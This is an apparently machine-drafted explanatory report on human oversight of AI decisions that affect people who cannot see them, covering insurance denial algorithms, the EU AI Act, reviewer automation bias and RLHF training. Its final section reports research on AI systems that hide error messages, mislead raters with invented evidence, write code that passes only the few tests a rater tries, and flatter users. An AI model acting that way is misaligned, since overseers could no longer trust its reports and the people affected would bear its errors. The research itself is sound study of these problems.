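# Oversight when the people affected by AI errors cannot see or check them

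## Who produces, checks and suffers from an AI output?

Many organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help make decisions about people who never use the software themselves. Hospitals use it to read scans, police forces to match faces, insurers to estimate how long a patient will need care, and employers to sort job applications. An employee reads the output, but if it is wrong, the harm falls on someone else, who may not know that a computer was involved. Oversight depends on someone noticing the mistakes, and the people a mistake would harm most are often the least able to notice it.

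### Four roles and one prediction

The developer builds the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, such as a hospital, insurer, employer or police force. The reviewer is a person who works for the deployer, reads the output and may accept, change or reject it. The affected person bears the consequences, whether or not they see the output. The same person can hold different roles at different times. A doctor who reviews an AI system's reading of a scan at work becomes an affected person when a bank's software scores her loan application.

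A case from 2019 shows all four. Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin, was in a nursing home with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, had sold her a Medicare Advantage policy, the private alternative to public health insurance for older Americans. *Denied by AI* (2023), an investigation by the US health news outlet STAT, describes what followed. The developer, NaviHealth, had built a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then produces a six-page report with an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date. Walter's estimated stay was 16.6 days.

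The reviewer worked for the developer, NaviHealth, which the deployer, Security Health Plan, had hired to manage its members' nursing home care. The reviewer, a medical director, cited the 16.6 days and asserted that Walter had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. The denial went out two days later, and the insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Medical notes from that month recorded that Walter could not dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help.

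How much the number mattered is in dispute. NaviHealth told STAT that the tool guides care planning and plays no part in coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, gives a fuller version in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over its own Medicare Advantage plans. By its account, about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use nH Predict during a patient's stay to plan the discharge and to help choose when to review the stay. Coordinators can approve more days but cannot refuse them, and doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians. The company says only these physicians can deny coverage, and that they do so without relying on the tool.

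That is one party's description of its own practice, and it does not match the records of Walter's case, which involved a different insurer. Even if the description is accurate, the estimate still affects the patient, because it helps set the day when someone asks whether the stay should end.

By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula knows that she is using AI, because she opened the program herself. She typed the question and can read the whole answer. She can test the formula by adding up a few rows by hand and comparing the totals, and she has good reason to do so because the spreadsheet is hers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a mole is dangerous may have no way to judge the reply, but can still show it to a doctor, whereas Walter had no output to show anyone.

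Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Challenging the Machine*, a set of recommendations on AI in US government decisions about individuals. Some systems face the public, and their effect on a person is immediately apparent. Others run in the background and support a decision that an official announces. They argue that agencies using background systems must take care that people can find out whether technology affected them.

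### What it takes to notice an error

To catch an error, a person must know that AI played a part, see the output and the inputs behind it, have the expertise to judge both, and have the time and motive to act. If any one of these conditions is missing, the person will usually let the error pass.

These conditions come before most of what people usually call a challenge. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes an idealised sequence in which someone learns of a harmful decision, asks for an explanation, considers whether a challenge is warranted, argues against the decision, hears the case in its favour and gets a ruling. Someone who never learns that there is an AI output to question either never starts this sequence or argues about something else.

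The conditions also affect different kinds of error differently. Landau and colleagues list several sources of error. The training data may be inaccurate, biased or irrelevant. The software may misstate the law or policy it is supposed to apply. The data about the individual may be wrong or incomplete. A human may misread an unclear recommendation. A probabilistic tool will also produce some errors even when no one makes a mistake.

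A patient who saw her own inputs could spot that the file says she lives with a daughter who moved away last year. A nurse could see that the estimate doesn't fit the chart. Neither could tell from one case that the training data contained too few patients with this injury, because that takes many cases and their recorded outcomes. So a reviewer can meet all four conditions for a single case and still miss a fault that shows only across thousands.

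A reviewer and three kinds of affected person are usually in roughly the following positions. "Applicant" here means anyone applying for a job, credit, benefits or asylum.

| | Knows AI played a part | Sees output and inputs | Has the expertise | Has time and motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Yes | Output yes, inputs in part | In the subject, seldom in the software | Often short of time; motive depends on the employer |
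| Patient | Seldom | Seldom | Knows own condition, seldom the medicine | Strong motive, little time or strength |
| Defendant | Only if police or prosecutors disclose it | Only through disclosure | Only through a lawyer or expert | Strong motive; time and money depend on the defence |
| Applicant | Sometimes, where a law requires notice | Seldom | Knows own history, seldom the criteria | Strong for asylum or benefits, weaker for one job among many |

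The reviewer does best in the first three columns, which is why organisations so often rely on a reviewer to notice errors. The reviewer's weak point is the last column. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes a target for 2023 in internal NaviHealth documents, under which staff had to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected or risk discipline. Potter is a critic of the insurance industry, but if staff did work under such a target, it would give a reviewer a reason not to find errors.

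*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a majority staff report from the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp a tool's recommendations, even where the insurer uses the tool only to approve requests. Reviewers whose employers apply no pressure can still be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available information contradicts it.

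Patients and defendants have the motive that a reviewer may lack. What they lack is sight of the thing they would need to question.

### Where the concern came from

American law addressed part of this problem before any of the work was automated. The US Constitution forbids government to take away a person's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", and the Supreme Court has derived specific duties from that phrase. *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950) requires notice "reasonably calculated" to inform the people concerned of what is happening. *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires an agency to give people a hearing before ending their welfare benefits, with a chance to present evidence and question witnesses before an impartial official. In other cases, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure to require, weighing the person's interest,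 the accuracy that extra procedure would add, and the burden on the government.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems were weakening these guarantees. Her main example was a computer system for public benefits that Colorado launched in September 2004. Programmers had altered more than 900 rules while translating them into code, and the system issued hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions about medical aid, food stamps and welfare. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its medical benefits within six months. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions but did not prevent these errors.

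Citron describes a sixty-year-old woman who loses her apartment, sleeps at her sister's house for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal rules count her as homeless, which can raise her food stamp allotment, but the Colorado system does not classify her that way. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. The system keeps no audit trail (a record of the facts and rules behind each step), so the woman cannot find out which happened and does not know what to argue at the hearing she is entitled to.

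An expert could read the code and find the faulty rule, but the *Mathews* test is an obstacle to hiring one. If the expert costs $50,000 and the faulty rule has cost this woman $500, a court that weighs her case alone will refuse the expense. But if the same rule has taken $500 from each of 2,000 people, the total loss is $1 million, far more than the expert's fee. Citron argued that courts should count the later cases that a single correction would fix. She also proposed that agencies build audit trails into their systems, test the software against cases with known answers, publish the source code, train hearing officers about automation bias, and require those officers to explain in detail how much they relied on the computer.

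Her argument has two limits. First, constitutional due process binds government, so a person turned down by a private employer or lender must rely on statutes or contracts instead. Second, Colorado's errors lay largely in rules that people had written and others could read with effort. A program such as nH Predict draws its estimate from the records of past patients, and no single line of it contains the reason Walter should leave on day 17. Landau and colleagues, who consider newer systems of this sort, think machine learning may make decisions harder to challenge but doesn't have to. They hold that agencies should not use techniques that make a challenge impossible.

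### Notice, explanation, access, appeal and remedy

Contestability is an affected person's practical ability to challenge a decision as wrong and have it corrected. It depends on several separate things, and a second case that STAT reported helps to distinguish them. Dolores Millam broke her leg in the summer of 2020, and her doctor ordered her to keep weight off it for at least six weeks. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an algorithm that predicted a nursing home stay of 15 days.

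Notice is information that someone has made a decision, or that AI contributed to it. At four o'clock on a Friday afternoon, Millam received notice that payment had ended. Landau and colleagues want government agencies to tell people about the automated part of a decision as well, because a person who knows only the result will not think to ask about the software.

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. UnitedHealth Group states that when Medicare coverage of a nursing home stay is ending, the home must give the patient a notice, but only patients who appeal receive the detailed explanation. Patients must therefore decide whether to appeal before they know the exact reasons. Diakopoulos uses a bank loan to distinguish explanation from justification. The explanation for a refusal might be that the applicant's debts are too high for their income. The justification would be that lending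 above that ratio breaks the bank's policy on responsible lending. An applicant can challenge the explanation by showing that the income figure is wrong, or the justification by arguing that fair lending rules override the policy.

Access means getting the data about the person, the output, and whatever else one needs to test the reasons. Christine Huberty, a lawyer who represents Medicare patients in Wisconsin for free, told STAT that she often finds the algorithm's report only after filing a legal complaint. NaviHealth replied that it routinely shares the findings, if not the report, with doctors and patients. People can also gain access by suing. According to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, a magistrate judge in March 2026 told UnitedHealth to produce a wide range of documents in the case over nH Predict.

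An appeal is a formal request for someone with authority to reconsider a decision. Medicare provides five levels of appeal. Millam and her daughter lost at the first level, which the insurer decided, and at the second, which an outside review body decided. They then won before a judge.

A remedy is whatever changes once a challenge succeeds, and a remedy in money does not undo the delay before it. The judge found that the insurer should pay for Millam's treatment in full, after a stay that had cost almost $40,000. Walter also won, but it took more than a year, and by then she had spent her life savings on her care.

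Whether anyone appeals depends partly on the kind of error. A false positive reports something that is not there, as the US government's "No Fly" system often did when it compared airline passengers with a list of suspected terrorists. Citron reports that more than half of the tens of thousands of matches sent to the national screening centre between 2003 and January 2006 were misidentifications. One airline pilot told the Senate that he had been detained about eighty times in a single year. He knew each time that something had gone wrong, although nobody would tell him why. A false negative misses something that is there, as when scan-reading software fails to mark a tumour. The patient goes home with an all-clear and has no reason to appeal.

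## Does a human reviewer protect the person affected?

When software misses a tumour, the patient usually depends on the doctor reviewing its output to catch the mistake. Lawmakers also rely on human reviewers. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets heavier duties for riskier uses of AI, requires human oversight in areas such as hiring, credit and policing.

### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

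The Act classes AI systems for these uses as high-risk, and its Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and to stop the system.

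Article 14 describes the overseers only as the people "to whom human oversight is assigned". The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online edition, requires the deployer to assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. So a hospital picks the doctor and a bank picks the loan officer. The patient and the borrower have no role in this oversight, although Article 26 requires deployers to tell many such people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or any consequence for an overseer who misses an error.

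Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But this requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and a false match in those settings can lead to someone being detained.

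None of these duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit and policing, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated 21 October 2026). The rules for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

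### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argued that such policies depend on abilities most reviewers lack. He examined 41 documents about government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and court rulings. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions. Fourteen stressed that officials could depart from the machine's advice. Seven, including the draft AI Act, called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

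An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having an employee sign each one. Courts have had to decide what counts as meaningful human intervention in a dispute over Uber's deactivation of drivers. Giving the employee real discretion does not reliably protect the person affected either. Police in London who reviewed matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending or missing court, but typically to detain people it had recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

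Many of the policies recommend explaining the algorithm to the reviewer. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. He thinks the difficulty lies in the task itself. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Green also argued that having a reviewer makes a faulty tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the program's accuracy and relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green saw a contradiction in this, because a score that isn't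 allowed to change any sentence has no use, and if it is allowed to, the doubts about its accuracy still matter.

People also tend to blame the reviewer. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the technology had not failed. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and the vendors had chosen to give it to detectives.

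Some of Green's own evidence supports human review. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a program that scores reports of neglect and abuse, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of its errors. So some reviewers in some settings do what the policies expect. Green accepts that better design could improve review, and he does not want agencies to act on unreviewed outputs. A defender of human review can add that much of the research measures average accuracy, and that a reviewer who makes average results slightly worse may still be worth having if they stop a few disastrous errors. Most of the studies Green cites also predate the chatbots that doctors now use, so newer experiments could have come out differently.

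### What reviewers catch in experiments

In 2025 Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and seven to nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors. One draft treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug, and only five doctors noticed. Afterwards, 15 of the 20 said they believed the drafts were safe to use.

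Doctors may be more selective about AI drafts at work than in a simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in pilots inside real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they sent. That would keep some errors from reaching patients. But an edit doesn't prove that the doctor looked for clinical errors. The drafts tended to be longer than what doctors write themselves, so some edits may only have shortened them.

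Training people to be critical of AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half the doctors saw the suggestions unaltered and scored 84.9% on average. The other half saw suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases and averaged 73.3%. If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the second group would have done better unaided.

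In other studies, AI made doctors more accurate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology on multiple-choice questions. Each doctor answered a question alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with the sources it cited, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

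That result shows AI helping doctors. Whether doctors caught the AI's errors is a separate matter, and the paper's counts allow one to work it out. Sorted by whether CORA was right, the 736 decisions look like this:

| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |

CORA alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors who had its help. When CORA was wrong, the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of 92 cases. In all 31, the doctor had been right before seeing CORA's answer and didn't change theirs.

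The cited sources had mixed effects. Chanda and colleagues looked at cases where a doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. When doctors thought none of the sources supported CORA's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small and the comparison wasn't randomized, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the result fits Green's warning about explanations. Article 14 expects overseers to interpret outputs with whatever tools are available, and a citation is one that a doctor would naturally use.

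Two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue under a microscope, found opposite effects of AI assistance on accuracy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their minds about whether the figure was above or below 25%. They were right to change in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so following the AI made their judgments at that threshold less accurate overall. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung samples with and without AI. Among 5,264 diagnoses with AI, 477 went from wrong to right, and more diagnoses improved than worsened.

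The largest experiment concerned hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose between the two in each pair. The applicants were real people whose performance the researchers had already measured. Some professionals had no AI, some had recommendations from a "generic" program that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and others had recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored both. The researchers told those with AI which program they had, and warned users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

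In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory program's advice as a fair one's, and their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. A warning did not change how often they followed the advice. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. The Lab, which is part of the European Commission, the body that proposed the AI Act, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

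Reviewers therefore catch some errors, but the proportion varies widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. An employer can change the interface and decide whether reviewers are accountable.

### Why a reviewer may skip a check worth making

Even a reviewer who could find an error may have little reason to look for it. In a simplified, hypothetical case, the AI's output is wrong 5% of the time, and a check always finds the error. Each check takes 5 units of the reviewer's time and effort. A missed error harms the reviewer by 20 units, perhaps through embarrassment or extra work, and harms the affected person by 10,000.

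The reviewer's expected gain from checking is 5% of 20, or 1. The check costs 5, so a reviewer who considers only their own costs skips it. The affected person then faces an expected loss of 5% of 10,000, or 500, which the check would have prevented.

More generally, such a reviewer checks only when

error rate × reviewer's own loss > cost of the check.

With these numbers, the reviewer would check only if the error rate exceeded 25%. Counting the affected person's loss, a check is worthwhile whenever more than one output in 2,000 is wrong. Most useful AI systems probably have error rates between these two, where a check is worthwhile but the reviewer has too little to gain from making it. This remains true as the software improves. If the error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the affected person is better off, but the reviewer's gain from checking falls to 0.2, while a check would still prevent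 an expected loss of 100.

Real checks are less reliable. If a check finds one error in three, about the proportion in the dermatology experiment, it spares the affected person about 167 units instead of 500. That is still over thirty times the cost of the check, but the reviewer's gain falls to a third of a unit.

Most doctors and caseworkers do care about the people they deal with, and even a little concern changes the calculation. A reviewer who gives the other person's loss 1% of the weight of their own counts a missed error as a loss of 120. The expected gain from checking rises to 6, which makes the check worthwhile. But this depends on how likely the reviewer thinks an error is. If they believe that only one output in 1,000 is wrong, the gain drops to 0.12. In the simulation with patient messages, 18 of the 20 doctors said they trusted the AI's performance.

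Employers also influence whose losses a reviewer counts. Gaudeul and colleagues paid the recruiters according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed, as a company might, and a rejected applicant's loss did not affect the recruiters' pay. In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. People who rate answers during AI training and never meet the eventual users face the same incentive.

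### What could change the result

A deployer can make checking easier for reviewers by giving them more time for each case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on a process at Cigna, an American health insurer, that gave its doctors almost no time. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* repeats the main figures. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. According to the lawsuits that followed, a program called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", identified claims that did not meet certain requirements, and doctors signed off the denials without reviewing the patients' claims.

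Cigna called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory". In its statement in InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, the company describes PxDx as a simple process for common, relatively low-cost tests and treatments, and denies that AI or an algorithm powers it. This denial matters to anyone who cites the case as an AI failure, but it matters less to the question of review, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, whatever software selected the claim.

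Patients sued in California and Connecticut, but no trial has yet tested the allegations. A California judge ruled partly in Cigna's favour, and the rest of that case continues. Both sides were still gathering evidence when they filed the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) on 24 August 2026, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a whole class of patients by 29 October. The trial is scheduled for 30 November 2027.

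Giving reviewers more time helps only to a degree. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave up a correct judgement for a wrong AI estimate in about 7% of assessments, whether or not they were under time pressure, though time pressure made the resulting errors larger. Checking also takes time, and a clinic that bought AI software to save time may not want its doctors to check every line. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The AI drafts often missed clinical context, and in some cases they could add to doctors' editing work.

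A reviewer also needs the authority to override the output without being penalised. Suppose an employer penalises the reviewer 20 units for every override. The reviewer then loses as much by finding an error as by missing one, and the gain from checking falls from 1 to zero. A target like the one reported at NaviHealth, which required staff to stay within 1% of the algorithm's projected days, could have this effect. But authority alone does not guarantee that a reviewer will protect the person affected. The professionals in the hiring experiment were free to reject any recommendation, and the American judges used their discretion mostly to detain more people.

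Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Green cites experiments in which this improved decisions. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order with 70 American doctors. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on difficult cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. With ordinary references and no AI, the score was 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI first did better by about nine percentage points.

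This is weak evidence against judging first, because the trial measured overall accuracy and planted no errors for the doctors to catch. The researchers also saw signs that the AI's supposedly independent opinion was influenced by the doctor's answer, which had been pasted in with the case. In the dermatology experiment, all the doctors answered first, and when they were right and CORA was wrong, they still gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases. If someone later questions the final decision, a recorded first judgement can at least be compared with it.

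Employers could also plant test errors, as the researchers did in the Pakistani trial. In the illustrative case, suppose the employer puts errors into 5% of cases and penalizes the reviewer 100 for each one missed. This raises the expected gain from checking by 5, to 6, which makes checking worthwhile. Regular test errors might also keep reviewers alert. Biro and colleagues suggested that their doctors had become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine.

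The tests would work only if reviewers could not tell planted errors from real ones, and the employer would have to remove any missed ones before they reached a patient. The tests would also cover only the kinds of error that the employer thought to plant. An employer could easily insert a misspelt drug name, but would find it much harder to imitate a fault that nobody has discovered, such as a program's poor performance on a rare injury.

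Liability would make the reviewer share the affected person's loss. In the illustrative case, a reviewer who had to pay 80 for each missed error, on top of the 20 it already costs them, would just break even on checking. But the reviewer would pay only if someone discovered the error and brought a claim. If the reviewer owed the full 10,000 but only one error in 200 led to a claim, liability would add 2.5 to the expected gain from checking, bringing it to 3.5, which is still less than the cost of the check. Personal liability could also put the blame on the wrong people, as in Detroit, where detectives were blamed for a system that their superiors had chosen.

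Making the deployer liable would put the cost of errors on the organisation that sets caseloads, targets and penalties. Without outside pressure, a deployer has little reason to look for errors that save it money. An insurer that wrongly refuses a claim keeps the money unless the patient appeals, so it gains nothing by training its doctors to spot wrongful refusals.

Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to publish evidence that the algorithm suits the decision and that its reviewers can oversee it effectively. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the case for it. Results from planted errors could be part of that evidence. The proposal covers only government agencies, so it would not apply to a private insurer such as Cigna.

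## Whose feedback trains the AI?

During an AI system's training, people rate large numbers of its outputs, and their ratings shape what it writes. Like the reviewers who later read the system's output, these raters have to notice errors, and the people affected by the errors are rarely among them.

### Learning from ratings

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns to predict text. Its developer then usually adjusts it through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would pick. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely.

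This procedure does not measure truth directly. A false statement reduces the model's reward only if raters notice such statements often enough for the reward model to learn to penalize them.

Some raters work for the developer, and others are users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. If the program drafts notes of medical appointments, the user is a doctor. She can tell whether a draft reads well and saved her time, but she may not remember whether the patient said he had stopped taking his blood thinner. The patient would know, but nobody asks him to rate the note.

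In a hypothetical example, an early version of the program writes 100 notes, ten of which contain a false statement about the patient. The doctor catches five of those and rejects another 20 notes for clumsy writing, so she approves 75. After training on her ratings, the program writes more smoothly, and 12 of its next 100 notes contain a false statement. She catches only two of these, because the errors now read like the rest of the note, and rejects five notes for style. Her approvals rise from 75 to 93, but the number of notes with false statements that enter patients' records doubles from five to ten.

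### Looking good and being good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out mathematically what RLHF rewards when raters see only part of what happened. Their rater is more rational than most real ones. She considers every course of events that fits what she saw, gives each a probability, and averages their values:

apparent value = sum of (probability she gives each possible course of events × its true value)

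The person giving feedback tends to prefer whichever option looks better to her. An option's apparent value matches its true value if she sees everything. When she doesn't, the two can differ, and training pushes the system towards whatever looks best to her.

Their main example is an AI assistant that has installed a graphics driver and can now try to install a second package, which works half the time. The rater sees only a log, and the assistant can either let the log show any failure or suppress error messages. A success is worth 11 to the rater, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5 because she also dislikes the concealment. Stopping after the driver is worth 1.

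If the log has no entries after the driver, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values the log at the average of −5 and 1, which is −2.

| | Installation works | Installation fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors shown (true and apparent value) | 11 | −4 | 3.5 |
| Errors hidden, true value | 11 | −5 | 3.0 |
| Errors hidden, apparent value | 11 | −2 | 4.5 |

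Hiding errors is the worse policy, but RLHF selects it because it looks better to the rater. RLHF would stop selecting it only if the rater were more than five-sixths sure that a log showing no errors meant a hidden failure.

However, a very suspicious rater can push the system to waste effort proving that it did its work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. They call this wasted effort "overjustification", and inflating the rater's estimate, as in the table, "deceptive inflation". They prove that if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly the best, and would not have chosen the best one, the chosen policy must show at least one of these faults. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view for the rater.

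One possible remedy is to tell the training software what the rater can see. In four small simulations, this led to the best policy three times. It failed in the case worked through above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppresses errors, so the software cannot infer from the ratings how much the rater minds the suppression.

In this model, the rater wants the right outcome and only lacks information. Patients face a further problem because a doctor may see an error and not think it worth correcting. Showing raters more would help fill in the missing information, but it would not make them give weight to someone else's loss.

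### An experiment and a failed replication

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to catch. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes to judge each answer. In a programming task, ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Raters earned more money for correct judgements. They saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

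| Task and source of the reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted as right, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

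Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests a rater was likely to try. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the resulting models misled people far less often.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* became a standard citation, but its numbers call for caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the reward model for the reading task never saw the passage. The language model saw a version cut so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from it, so it had little chance to learn to be right and learned to be persuasive instead. When they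 retrained one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the study with human raters or retrain the programming model, although the software had also cut off about a third of that model's prompts.

The second version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They wrote that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose because real raters do not have time to check long texts. The critics point out that the original paper never mentioned this.

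Chandna and colleagues are right that the experiment is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, where a competent developer would supply the passage. It may be closer to cases where the patient is absent. A doctor who rates a note from memory is like a reward model that never saw the story, and supplying the source, as Chandna and colleagues suggest, is impossible if no one recorded the appointment. But when they withheld the passages from the newer model, its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose, though it did little better than guessing.

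### Flattery and hindsight

Stronger evidence that approval can mislead training comes from a ChatGPT update. In April 2025 OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' published rules, quotes OpenAI's explanation that an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made the model more sycophantic.

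Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, measured how often rewards favour agreement over truth. For factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Optimising for reward can therefore also make a model more truthful, if the ratings favour correction.

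A model's bias toward agreeing with users can affect people outside the conversation, because the user's mistaken belief may be about them. A caseworker might ask for a summary of a file and mistakenly add that the applicant seems to be hiding income. If the model agrees, the applicant may lose a benefit, and the caseworker has no reason to click thumbs-down. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the reply, as the caseworker does here, but they did not test this.

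Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents RLHF from increasing sycophancy while changing the model as little as possible, but they have not yet tested how well it works in practice. The developer would also need training questions on which it knows the user is wrong. It can easily check answers to trivia questions, but a stranger's income is much harder to check.

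Another remedy is to ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained one shopping chatbot on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as finding out that the new television lacks the required resolution. A language model played the customers during training. Two hundred people then tried the results:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after an outcome |
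|---|---|---|
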